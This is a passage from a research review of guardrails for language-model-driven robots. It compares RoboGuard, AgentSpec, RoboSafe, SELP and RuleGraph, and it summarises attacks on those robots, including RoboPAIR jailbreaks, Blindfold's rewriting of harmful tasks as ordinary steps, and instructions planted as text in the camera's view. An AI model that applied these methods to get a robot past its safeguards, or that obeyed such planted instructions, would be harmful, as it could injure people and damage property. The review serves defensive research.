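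### What the error rates mean for a household

Malicious requests are presumably rare in an ordinary home, which makes even a small false positive rate expensive. Suppose a family gives its robot 1,000 requests a month, about 33 a day, and one of them is malicious. The rates above would then have these results:

| Filter | Chance of blocking the malicious request | Safe requests blocked per month |
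|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (on Ministral-8B) | 46% | 7 |
| Pinpoint | 95% | 60 |
| MADRA with GPT-4o | 97% | about 150 |
| HarmBench with context (on Ministral-8B) | 97% | 946 |

The rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. MADRA's figure may also overstate how often it would refuse safe requests in ordinary use, because its researchers wrote safe test requests to resemble dangerous ones, such as microwaving a ceramic bowl.

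Pinpoint would wrongly refuse about two of the family's chores a day, and only one in 64 of its alarms would be genuine. People who see that many false alarms tend to ignore the warnings or switch the filter off. For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.1%.

None of these tests could show that a filter like Llama Guard has a rate that low. Lu and colleagues used 150 harmless tasks, and Llama Guard 2 flagged none of them on Ministral-8B. The true rate could still be 2%, or 20 blocked chores a month. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe requests with no false alarms.

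A false alarm does less damage if the robot asks for confirmation instead of refusing. But the confirmation would have to come from the owner, for instance through a phone, because a visitor who has given a harmful order would confirm it.

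## 2025 to 2026: checking plans and actions against explicit rules

A filter that classifies requests relies on their wording, which the attacker controls. A plan is harder to disguise because it must follow a fixed format for the robot to execute it. An ordinary program can read that format and compare the plan with a list of rules before the robot moves. For example, however a visitor words a request to send the robot to the kitchen, the plan must include a call that takes it there.

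A separate program applies each rule the same way every time, whatever the user has told the planner. Rules in the planner's own prompt give less assurance, because the model may break them. *LAD-VF* (2025), a paper on robot planning, notes the same problem.

### Rules about time

Many rules for robots concern time, such as never entering a certain room or always turning the stove off after use. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the usual "not" (`!`), "and" (`&`) and "if … then" (`->`):

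- `G p` means that p is true at every step.
- `F p` means that p is true now or at some later step.
- `X p` means that p is true at the next step.
- `p U q` means that p stays true until q becomes true.

p and q stand for statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot goes to the kitchen". The rule never to go to the kitchen becomes `G(!goto(kitchen))`. The rule to switch the stove off after switching it on becomes `G(switchon(stove) -> F(switchoff(stove)))`. A plan has a last step, so "always" means at every step of the plan.

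### RoboGuard and the wet floor

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail that uses temporal logic. The same five researchers had earlier created RoboPAIR. To see how RoboGuard works, suppose a household robot must never enter a room with a wet floor. Its map contains a hall, a study and a kitchen with a puddle on the floor. A visitor asks the robot to check whether the kitchen window is closed.

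1. Before the robot starts work, its developer writes general rules in ordinary language and describes the robot's functions. Here the only rule is the one about wet floors. In the experiments there were three, which told the robot to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas.
2. The robot keeps its map as a network. Paths connect the rooms, and each object has a link to the place from which the robot can reach it.
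3. A second language model receives the rules, the functions and the current map. It reasons about each rule in turn and writes the formulas that the rule requires in this scene, in this case `G(!goto(kitchen))`. If there are several formulas, RoboGuard joins them with "and". The model never sees the user's request, so a user can't jailbreak it by talking to the robot.
4. The planner writes its plan, and RoboGuard translates each call into a statement that is true at that step.
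5. Standard software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and reads the plan step by step. This one needs two states, "compliant" and "violated". Only `goto(kitchen)` leads from the first to the second, and nothing leads back.
6. If the automaton ends in an acceptable state, the robot runs the plan. If not, RoboGuard replaces it.

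| Step of the plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| `goto(hall)` | compliant |
| `goto(kitchen)` | violated |
| `inspect(window_1, "Is it closed?")` | violated |

The verdict is that the robot may not run this plan. A plan to go through the hall to the study would pass unchanged.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the replacement as a plan that follows the original as far as the rules allow, but their printed algorithm returns only the safety formula. Many plans satisfy `G(!goto(kitchen))`, including one in which the robot stays where it is. If the robot stayed put, the visitor would experience that as a refusal, unless the planner tried again and found another way to look at the window.

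RoboGuard repeats the check as the map grows. In one physical trial, the jailbreak prompt was to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so the guardrail allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot had found someone, the model wrote a formula that kept the robot from driving towards that person.

The formulas have to be exact. In the interface that Ravichandran and colleagues used, `inspect` also drives the robot to the object. A plan that goes to the hall and then inspects the window never calls `goto(kitchen)`, so it would satisfy the formula even though the robot would drive through the puddle. `goto` also finds its own route, so a trip to a room beyond the kitchen could take the robot through the water. To enforce the rule, the model would have to write a formula that forbids these other calls too.

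### Unsafe plans with and without RoboGuard

The tests used GPT-4o as the planner and the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR study, with ten wordings of each. Each wording ran in three kinds of simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. In some trials, RoboPAIR ran directly against the guarded robot and received information about the guardrail after each attempt. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

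| Attack | What the attacker knows about the guardrail | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | nothing | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR | its verdicts | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR | its verdicts and map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR | its verdicts, rules and formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR | all of these | – | 5.2% |

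The paper's summary reports a success rate below 3% with the guardrail, but that figure excludes the two best-informed attackers. Full knowledge roughly doubled the number of successes, from about 5 to 11 in 210. The rate is still very low, although RoboPAIR had only five rounds per jailbreak and a patient attacker could use more.

Ravichandran and colleagues also argue that the guardrail puts attackers at a disadvantage, because developing a jailbreak took 5 to 12 times as much text processing as one check. This isn't much of an obstacle, since an attacker only has to develop a working jailbreak once, while the owner has to run a check on every plan.

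The guardrail blocked none of the ten safe tasks, such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant. Ten tasks are too few to detect a false positive rate of a few percent.

On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without the guardrail and in none with it. The researchers suggest that the guardrail did better here than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder. Chance alone could explain the difference, since a guardrail that fails 2.3% of the time would block every attack in 35 independent trials about 44% of the time.

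The results depend heavily on how well the second model reasons. In the simulated office building, 4.3% of the attacks succeeded when that model reasoned step by step, and 12.8% when it had to write the formulas straight away. RoboGuard also did much worse on household tasks in the October 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues.

### Checking each action just before it happens

RoboGuard checks a whole plan at once. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for rules that a program tests before each action. A rule names the action that triggers it, a condition to check and a response:

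```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Whenever the robot is about to pour something, the program looks up the target in a list of things that may get wet. A houseplant is on the list and a laptop isn't, so the robot may water the plant but must stop before pouring water on the laptop. A rule can also make the program ask the user for permission, run a prepared corrective action, or have the language model reconsider.

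Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and unsafe instructions. The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the unsafe tasks without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. Checking the conditions took about a thousandth of a second, in tasks that lasted ten seconds on average.

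The researchers needed only 12 rules for 250 unsafe tasks, and the pouring rule covered 96 of them. But they based the rules on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the rules may fit this benchmark too closely. They left most of the tasks out of the examples used to develop the rules, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the tasks they left out involve the same kinds of hazard.

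*RoboSafe* (2025) reports a much worse result for AgentSpec on the same benchmark, with guarded robots still carrying out 66% of the unsafe tasks. That paper presents a competing guardrail, and the planners and simulated robots may have differed. Such a large gap most likely comes from the two teams using different rules. AgentSpec is a language for writing rules, so its protection can range from complete to slight depending on who writes them.

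RoboSafe writes its own checks during the task. Its guardrail model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looks at the scene and the proposed action, retrieves three similar cases from memory, and writes short conditions that a program then tests. It uses two kinds of check:

- The forward check asks whether the next action is dangerous in the present scene. Turning on a microwave is fine if it contains soup but not if it contains a fork. If any condition detects a danger, the guardrail blocks the action.
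- The backward check compares the robot's recent actions with rules about order. Some actions must come before others, some must follow within a set number of steps, and some must follow immediately. If the robot has turned on the stove and is about to exceed the limit for turning it off, the guardrail inserts that step and then lets the robot resume its task.

The table shows the results from *RoboSafe*, averaged over three robot agents, all using GPT-4o. The prompt rules come from Lu and colleagues. ThinkSafe uses a language model to judge every action.

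| Guardrail | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks carried out with a role-play jailbreak | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 87% | 96% |
| Rules in the prompt | 75% | 74% | 39% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 67% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 7% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 5% | 89% |

RoboSafe is the only one of these guardrails that stopped nearly all of the unsafe tasks without disrupting the safe ones. It did less well on long tasks with rules about the order of steps, where agents produced a safe plan 37% of the time, up from 10% without a guardrail.

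The jailbreak column is weaker evidence than it appears. The unguarded agents correctly refused only about 2% of the plain requests, so the jailbreak had almost no refusals to overcome. The attack also didn't adapt to the guardrail. *RoboSafe* attributes its resistance to reasoning from the scene and the robot's actions, independently of the jailbreak prompt. But the guardrail model also reads the user's request to find similar cases and to write the rules about order. RoboGuard's designers protected their model by deliberately keeping the request from it.

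The reported delay is also hard to interpret. The paper gives 0.15 seconds per action with RoboSafe and 0.13 without it. The difference of 0.02 seconds is very little time for a large vision-language model to examine a scene and write conditions, so it probably covers mainly the time taken to run checks that have already been written.

Two demonstrations on a real robot arm show a drawback of checking one action at a time. In one, the arm was to swing a knife, and in the other it was to drop a wooden cube on a figure lying below. The guardrail stopped both, but only after the arm had picked up the knife or the cube. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A check just before an action can use the most concrete information about the scene, but by then the robot may have carried out part of the plan. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous, for instance if a stove is already on.

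### Applying rules while the model writes the plan

A guardrail can also prevent the planner from writing a forbidden step. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing how likely the language model is to choose each possible next word.

SELP first translates the user's command into temporal logic. A model explains and rewords the command in 20 ways, and a second model writes ten formulas for each wording. Software groups the 200 formulas by meaning, and SELP uses the largest group. The reasoning is that if a translator is right more than half the time, the majority will usually be right. Voting works well against random errors, but it helps less when the model misreads an ambiguous command the same way each time, because the wrong formula then wins.

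SELP then turns the formula into an automaton that tracks the plan as the planner writes it. Suppose a drone must visit landmark B before landmark A. The planner has written "Goto", and its probabilities for the next word are 0.75 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.04 for D. Going to A first would violate the formula, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others. B's probability rises to 0.76 (0.19 ÷ 0.25), so the planner will probably choose it. An older system, Safety Chip, instead prompts the model to try again after it produces a forbidden action.

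SELP raised the share of tasks completed as commanded by 10.8% for drones and 20.4% for a robot arm, compared with the best earlier planner. Part of the improvement came from training the planner further on efficient plans.

Wu and colleagues define a safe plan as one that complies with the user's command. This definition makes sense when a drone's operator is honest, but an attacker who gives the command also supplies the rules. The method would help against jailbreaks only if the rules came from the owner or manufacturer and the user couldn't change them. Like Pinpoint, it may not work with a closed commercial model.

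*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of control to the conditions that make a plan executable, such as having an empty gripper before grasping something. The method treats each action as a single unit, which cuts the memory needed from over 107 terabytes to under 2 gigabytes. On a real tabletop robot, the method guaranteed that every plan met its preconditions and goals. The guarantee covers whatever someone has encoded, so if the goal is harmful and no safety rule excludes it, the method would make the harmful plan more reliable too.

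### Completing only the safe part of a request

RoboGuard's checks accept or reject a plan as a whole. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should carry out only the legitimate part of a mixed request. They presented a planner for this purpose, RuleGraph, in October 2026.

RuleGraph starts from six general principles, such as keeping exits clear and not creating hazards. A model turns these into specific rules for the room before it receives the request. Another model then splits the request into parts and judges each in the context of the whole. In one example, the request is to tidy a living room, switch on the TV and balance an open bottle on top of it. The second model rejects the part about the bottle, and the rest becomes the goal.

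Three of the rules matter here, each protecting one object. RuleGraph writes a separate plan for each rule. A program checks that the robot could physically carry out the plan, and a language model judges whether the plan complies with the rule. If not, the planner revises it, with up to seven rounds in the experiments. RuleGraph then combines the plans in pairs, forming the branching "graph", and checks each result against the rules of both until one plan satisfies all three. The judge isn't given the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its verdict.

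Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph on 70 purely harmful requests based on RoboGuard's test and on 97 longer requests of their own, most of which mixed harmless tasks with one harmful task. They compared it with RoboGuard, with a system in which one model judges a single plan, and with SafePlan, which screens the request and then checks the plan against model-written conditions. In the last column, a request counts as correctly handled if the robot completed all of the safe part and none of the harmful part.

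| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded, harmful requests | The same, with an attacker who sees the guardrail's decisions | Attacks that succeeded, mixed requests | Mixed requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | – | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| One plan, one judge | 4.3% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

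RuleGraph also completed all 40 purely safe requests, so it doesn't get its perfect safety score by refusing everything. The samples were small, so its true failure rate could still be about 4% on the harmful requests and 3% on the mixed ones. The last column favours RuleGraph because the researchers designed both the test and the planner around mixed requests.

The graph may matter less than its place in the system's name suggests. When the researchers replaced only the graph, using a single plan that had to satisfy all the rules at once, the system still handled 67% of the mixed requests correctly. Most of the gain over the other guardrails therefore seems to come from splitting the request and setting a safe goal. Two of the 97 attacks succeeded without the graph and none succeeded with it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

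The graph also requires many model calls. A request that involves eight rules can require up to 15 separate plans (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), and the system needs at least one call to write each plan and another to judge it.

Unlike RoboGuard, RuleGraph offers no proof that the final plan complies with the rules, because the rules are written in ordinary language and a model judges compliance. One stage can still catch a mistake made at another. But GPT-4o filled every role in the main tests, and if it misses a hazard in one role, it may miss it in the others.

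### What a proof of compliance covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's checking stage always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. This holds even if a prompt has jailbroken the planner, because the automaton rejects any plan that breaks a formula. The proof assumes that the formulas describe what is dangerous in the scene, and the researchers acknowledge that safety depends on this.

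First, this assumption can fail because a rule is missing. With AgentSpec, someone has to anticipate each kind of hazard. RoboGuard's broad rules cover more cases, but a developer still has to choose them. For a robot that searches for disaster victims, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing rescuers. With the new rules, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, so RoboGuard can adapt to a new setting if someone has decided what matters there.

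Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) consider hand-written rules too hard to obtain and transfer, so in *PROTEA* they have a language model judge each step of a plan against an updated description of the scene. Their checker is meant to catch harmful steps scattered through an ordinary plan, whether they come from a jailbreak or from a hidden trigger planted in the planner.

RoboGuard can also fail when its rules are correct but its map is wrong. If the camera misses the puddle, the map shows a dry kitchen and nothing on it prompts RoboGuard's model to write a formula, so the plan passes the compliance check and the robot drives in. Ravichandran and colleagues list this among their method's limits and say that robots need separate safeguards for perception.

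Errors by the model that writes the rules have caused the most problems in practice. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their tests to a wrong formula. In one case, the danger was an oven left running with its door open, but the model wrote `G(!switchoff(oven))`, which forbids the robot from turning the oven off, and the automaton correctly enforced that formula.

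In another of their examples, the model's rules prohibited the robot from switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not from removing it from its outlet, which also disables it. The rules also required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. This is puzzling because RoboGuard's model isn't supposed to receive the attacker's request. The match may be a coincidence. But if Taheri and colleagues tested a version that passed the request to the model, that version lacked RoboGuard's main protection, and their results understate RoboGuard's effectiveness.

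Wang, Poskitt and Sun found similar errors when they had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. A rule about lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was picking one up, and a rule about the stove missed a kettle full of wine. Another rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. They report that the rules caught 71% of unsafe cases (recall). They describe a second figure, 95.56%, in one place as the share of interventions that were justified (precision) and in another as the share of risky cases stopped. The second description can't be right if recall is 71%.

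RoboSafe could make such errors persist, because it adds new rules to its memory if they run without a programming error, even if they are wrong. A faulty rule can then serve as an example for later rules.

Even a correct formula covers only what its statements can express. For example, `goto(desk)` is the same call whether the robot moves slowly or quickly, and whether or not it is carrying a full cup. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes temporal logic as restricted to areas where actions have simple effects, such as navigation. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when a robot's physical dynamics are critical, but say a developer could use a different formal language in the same design.

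The designers have several answers to faulty rules. Ravichandran and colleagues expect better models to cope with larger maps and longer lists of rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun recommend stating requirements more precisely, and AgentSpec lets users review model-written rules before they take effect. Review is an advantage of explicit rules over a trained filter, since anyone who knows the notation can see that `G(!switchoff(oven))` is backwards. Review suits AgentSpec, where a dozen rules can serve for months, but RoboGuard writes new formulas as its map changes, and no owner could read them all before the robot moves.

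## 2025 to March 2026: harmless-looking commands and other routes to harmful motion

Rules and filters work best when something in the request or the plan looks dangerous, but requests and plans that lead a robot to cause harm often look harmless. Suppose the owner of a household robot has told it not to let the butter melt, and a visitor asks it to pick up the butter, go to the windowsill and put down what it is holding. Following these everyday commands will melt the butter on a sunny July afternoon, though not in January.

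To predict this, a guardrail would need information that the commands don't contain. The last command doesn't mention butter, so the guardrail would have to track what the robot is holding. It would also have to take into account that the sun is on the windowsill and that sunshine melts butter.

Harmful text is easier to judge than harmful motion because most of what makes it harmful is in the words themselves. Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that a chatbot shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe, but tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Context can matter for text too, since the right answer to a question about drug doses can depend on who is asking. But a developer can collect examples of dangerous answers and train a model to avoid them, and nobody can compile a list of dangerous ways to tilt a kettle. Robey, Ravichandran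 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, a paper that Barez co-wrote, therefore call for guardrails that take context into account.

The RoboPAIR trials showed that a robot's permitted actions can combine into a harmful task. Later studies found that an attacker can exploit this with requests that contain no harmful language, and sometimes without talking to the robot.

### Requests phrased as ordinary steps

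In March 2026, Huang and colleagues presented Blindfold, an attack that gives the robot a series of ordinary steps in place of a harmful request. (Theirs is the paper on action-level manipulation that reports separate rates for getting past the safeguards and for achieving the physical result.)

They began with 100 harmful instructions and Llama-3.1-8B as the planner. When they stated the instructions openly, fewer than 55% of each type got past the model's safety training, and fewer than 30% of those had the intended result. They then rewrote the instructions by hand as harmless-looking steps. Far more of these got past the safety training, but many still didn't have the intended result because the writers had misjudged what the robot could do in that room.

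Blindfold automates the rewriting. A language model on the attacker's computer writes the steps, and an ordinary program checks whether they are feasible before the attacker sends anything to the robot. For example, a robot with one arm can pick up a cup only if it is near the cup and its hand is empty. If a step breaks such a condition, the model tries again. Singh and colleagues used similar checks to make robots more reliable at household chores.

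The attacker must have seen the room beforehand, and the objects must still be roughly where they were. But the attacker needs no trial and error on the robot itself.

The main test used 187 requests from two existing collections, eight language models and VirtualHome, a household simulator. Every planner had the safety prompt from the POEX study, and each attack got one attempt per request. More than 80% of Blindfold's requests passed on every model. For the attacks from *BadRobot* and POEX, fewer than 55% passed on the open models and fewer than 40% on the closed ones. A single attempt is a poor test of POEX, because Lu and colleagues designed it to search on a model whose internals it can read.

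Blindfold's pass rates remained above 85% with three other planning systems, including Code as Policies and VoxPoser, and above 90% in three other simulators. Huang and colleagues also sent 20 of the instructions 100 times each, and more than 90% passed. The high pass rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on chance or on one robot interface.

However, a high pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the planner made a mistake, since a robot that refused to pick things up and put them down would be useless. The important measure is how many of the accepted requests ended in harm.

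### Multiplying the two rates

The table shows the share of all requests that led to the intended harm. This is the pass rate multiplied by the study's "task success rate", which counts only requests that passed. The table covers two planners, GPT-4o and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4, with parts of the attack removed.

| Version of the attack | GPT-4o: passed × worked = total | Phi-4: passed × worked = total |
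|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27.4% × 26.4% = 7% | 29.7% × 12.2% = 4% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88.4% × 41.9% = 37% | 95.9% × 19.3% = 19% |
| Blindfold without the part that disguises the purpose | 59.8% × 80.1% = 48% | 61.0% × 49.2% = 30% |
| Complete Blindfold | 93.2% × 77.6% = 72% | 98.1% × 46.9% = 46% |

Removing the feasibility check cut the share of requests that led to harm by about half on GPT-4o and by more than half on Phi-4, a larger drop than removing the disguise caused on either model. Removing the disguise had the larger effect on pass rates, lowering them by more than 30 percentage points on both models, while removing the feasibility check lowered them by about five points on GPT-4o and two on Phi-4.

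A researcher who measured only refusals would have dismissed the most valuable part of this attack. The result also shows how much protection came from the difficulty of writing a workable plan. Without a feasibility check, more than half of the requests that GPT-4o accepted produced no workable plan, and a fairly simple program removed much of that protection.

GPT-4o stopped slightly more of the complete attack's requests than Phi-4 did, but a much larger share of all requests to it ended in harm. Huang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more dangerous once an attacker has got past their safeguards. The comparison is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a range of 60.3% to 74.5% for the task success rates of all eight models, and the rates used here, 77.6% for GPT-4o and 46.9% for Phi-4, fall outside it. If the range is right, between 56% and 69% of all requests to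 GPT-4o ended in harm, compared with between 59% and 73% for Phi-4, so Phi-4's share could even be higher.

### Twelve of twenty on a robot arm

For the physical trials, Huang and colleagues used a six-jointed xArm 6 with two depth cameras and GPT-4o as the planner. They chose 20 harmful instructions, five from each of four groups: harm with a tool, direct bodily harm, damage to objects and invasion of privacy. They used a toy in place of the person and water in place of any dangerous liquid, but the planner's descriptions still referred to a person or a dangerous liquid.

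Of the 20 requests, 18 passed and 12 led to the intended act. The paper reports this as an attack success rate of 90% and a task success rate of 67%, the latter counting only the 18 requests that passed. Out of all 20 requests, 60% succeeded. With so few trials, this is compatible with the 72% from the simulator. The 20 instructions were all different, which makes the result more informative than one from a few tasks repeated many times. But some, such as eavesdropping on a conversation or copying private emails, are odd tasks for an arm, and it isn't obvious what movement would complete them.

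The researchers gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that vision errors wouldn't obscure the results. This is reasonable for a study of planning, but it excluded misjudged positions, which often caused failures in the POEX trials. Attacks would probably succeed less often on a robot that has to locate objects itself.

The arm's built-in safe mode was on throughout, limiting its speed, acceleration and joint angles. These limits can't prevent harm that doesn't depend on fast or extreme movement. Barez recommends adding an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Ten of the 20 instructions targeted a person, and such zones might have stopped many of them. They wouldn't have stopped the arm from breaking a bottle or photographing a document.

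The eight language models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be better at predicting what a series of steps will do, but they would not necessarily refuse, since the robot agents running on GPT-6 models accepted even openly harmful tasks.

### Three defences that looked in the wrong place

Huang and colleagues then tested three defences with GPT-4o as the planner. They adapted each defence using SafeAgentBench, which should have given the defences an advantage because some of the test requests came from the same collection. With no defence, 93.2% of Blindfold's requests passed.

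- Llama Guard cut the pass rate to 86.1%.
- SafeDecoding changes the probabilities of the planner's next words to make harmful answers less likely. It cut the rate to 88.7%.
- VeriSafe, originally for software that operates phone apps, checks the output against rules in a formal language. It cut the rate to 76.5%.

Llama Guard and SafeDecoding performed as one would expect if the danger isn't in the wording. VeriSafe did better because it examines actions, but it still let through more than three-quarters of the requests.

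The paper gives only pass rates for these tests, so the effect on actual harm is uncertain. VeriSafe stopped 16.7% of all requests. If all of them would have led to harm, the total harm rate fell from 72% to 56%. If all of them would have failed anyway, VeriSafe prevented no harm. Huang and colleagues also report no false positive rates, which are important here because a defence can stop an attack made of ordinary steps by blocking ordinary steps.

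They recommend that guardrails use live camera images and check the robot's whole course of action against safety rules. Formal plan checks can do much better than VeriSafe did. RoboGuard and SafePlan did so in tests by Taheri and colleagues, although those tests did not use Blindfold's attacks. RuleGraph also has a judge that looks for parts of a request that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and it removes the fewest parts needed to break up the combination. In the butter example, it could drop the trip to the windowsill, but only if it had information about the sun.

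### Instructions in the robot's surroundings

Many planners receive camera images and use models that can read text in them. A planner may then follow a written instruction as though the robot's owner had given it. The attacker needs no access to the microphone or the app, and a filter that screens only the user's request does not check the text in the image.

In *CHAI* (October 2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this with misleading signs. In simulation, the signs redirected up to 73% of emergency drone landings, 82% of driving decisions and 96% of decisions by an aerial object-tracking system. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%.

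In one example from Burbano and colleagues, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to go on, but decided to drive on when the same word appeared in different colours. A developer who tried a few signs by hand could therefore easily conclude that the system was safe.

The signs in *CHAI* divert a robot from its existing task. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, used written instructions to give a robot harmful tasks when its user had asked for nothing. They tested 3,957 harmful instructions in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, with six vision-language models as planners. The success rate ranged from 21% on Claude 3.5 to 75% on Qwen3-VL-Plus, and was 59% on GPT-4o.

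On Qwen3-VL-Plus, 29% of harmful instructions succeeded when the researchers gave them to the model directly, and 57% succeeded when they put the same unaltered instructions into the scene as text. Li and colleagues say this is because robots don't "think twice" about information from their surroundings. Another possible explanation is that safety training contains many harmful requests from users but few harmful instructions that appear as text in a scene.

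Text in the scene can also stop a robot from doing its job. The share of harmless tasks that the planner handled successfully fell from 60% to 14% on Qwen3-VL-Plus and from 53% to 13% on GPT-4o. (The paper gives the relative fall for GPT-4o as 56.6%, but these figures imply about 75%.)

Two defences helped only partly. On Qwen3-VL-Plus, the safety filter Qwen3Guard reduced the full attack's success rate from 75% to 52%, and another defence, SAP, reduced it to 65%. Qwen3Guard was much more effective against the unaltered instructions, cutting their success rate from 57% to 18%. An evaluation that used only those instructions would have greatly overstated how well the filter protects against the full attack.

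These success rates probably reflect how often the models accepted harmful instructions more than how often they could carry them out. The researchers laid the text over simulated camera images, and GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed only 65% of the simple harmless tasks, so it would be surprising if it could carry out 75% of the harmful ones. The vehicle trials in *CHAI* are better evidence that the problem exists outside a simulator.

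Written instructions are also a problem for guardrails that look at the scene. EMBGuard, for example, never receives the user's request, but its camera image would include a notice on the wall, so the notice could influence both EMBGuard and the planner.

### Robots whose models write no code

Vision-language-action models produce motor commands directly, so an attacker doesn't need valid code. Most of these models can't refuse in words. The success of a harmful request depends largely on whether the robot is skilled enough to complete the movement.

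Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested one such model, π0.5, on five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl. They kept each task the same but changed the reason given for it. Some reasons were harmless, while others implied harm, stated it as a fact or announced it outright. They also recorded how often three text filters and human readers identified the instruction as harmful.

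| Reason given | Tasks completed by π0.5 | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by WildGuard | Flagged by Qwen3Guard | Judged harmful by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Harm stated as fact | 96.6% | 33% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Harm announced outright | 95.4% | 92% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

The robot completed nearly every task, whatever the reason. The filters caught the blunt requests but missed nearly all of those that implied harm, most of which people recognised as harmful. When Karne and Balaji adjusted the filters' thresholds for robot instructions so that they wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of harmless ones, the robot still completed 50% to 90% of the tasks with implied harm without a warning. To bring that share below 50%, most filters had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions, which would mean about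 100 false alarms for a household that makes 1,000 requests a month.

Interpreting instructions better can help only if the attacker explains why they want the action done. A sensible attacker would simply ask the robot to turn on the stove, and neither a filter nor a person could tell from that sentence that the request was harmful.

A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 19 of 20 tasks without an attached reason, but none of the 560 with a harmful or harmless one. Its training had included only one fixed wording for each task, and it failed when the extra sentence was added. If the researchers hadn't tested harmless reasons too, these failures would have looked like refusals.

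Karne and Balaji also trained a simple classifier on π0.5's internal activity to detect harmful intent. It flagged only 12% to 16% of the harmful instructions, while Pinpoint, a similar filter, caught about 95% of malicious requests to language-model planners. Karne and Balaji's technique separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the vision-language model that π0.5 builds on, so training for robot control seems to have made the intent harder to detect. Vocabulary may explain part of the success on the vision-language model, since a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well. It can't explain the drop on π0.5, because both models received the same instructions.

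An attacker can also interfere with the model's camera input. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes image patches that an attacker can place in the camera's view without knowing the model's design. In simulation, the patches made robots fail their tasks substantially more often, which is different from making them perform an act the attacker has chosen. The paper also presents a defence that reduces the patches' effect.

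The best physical evidence on these models comes from *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs tasks that require much the same movement but differ in one object or target, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In simulation, the four models tested completed more of the dangerous tasks as training on safe tasks made them more skilful.

On a real Franka Panda arm, the model π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching dangerous ones, with a soft mannequin standing in for a baby and harmless substitutes for other hazards. The small difference doesn't show that the model recognised the danger. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but came within a moment of causing harm in 61%, often failing at the end because of a poor grip or a slight misalignment. A more dexterous robot would cause harm in these cases.

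Such a model can't refuse in words, but training can teach it to stop before completing a dangerous task. Chen and colleagues added training examples in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to approach, and then returns to its resting position. On the real arm, the number of completed dangerous tasks fell from 198 in 500 trials to 2, and the success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same. But the examples came from the same set of scenarios as the test, so the model might still carry out dangerous tasks of an unfamiliar kind. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and dangerous tasks that are hard to tell apart, such as handing a baby a safe object or an unsafe one.

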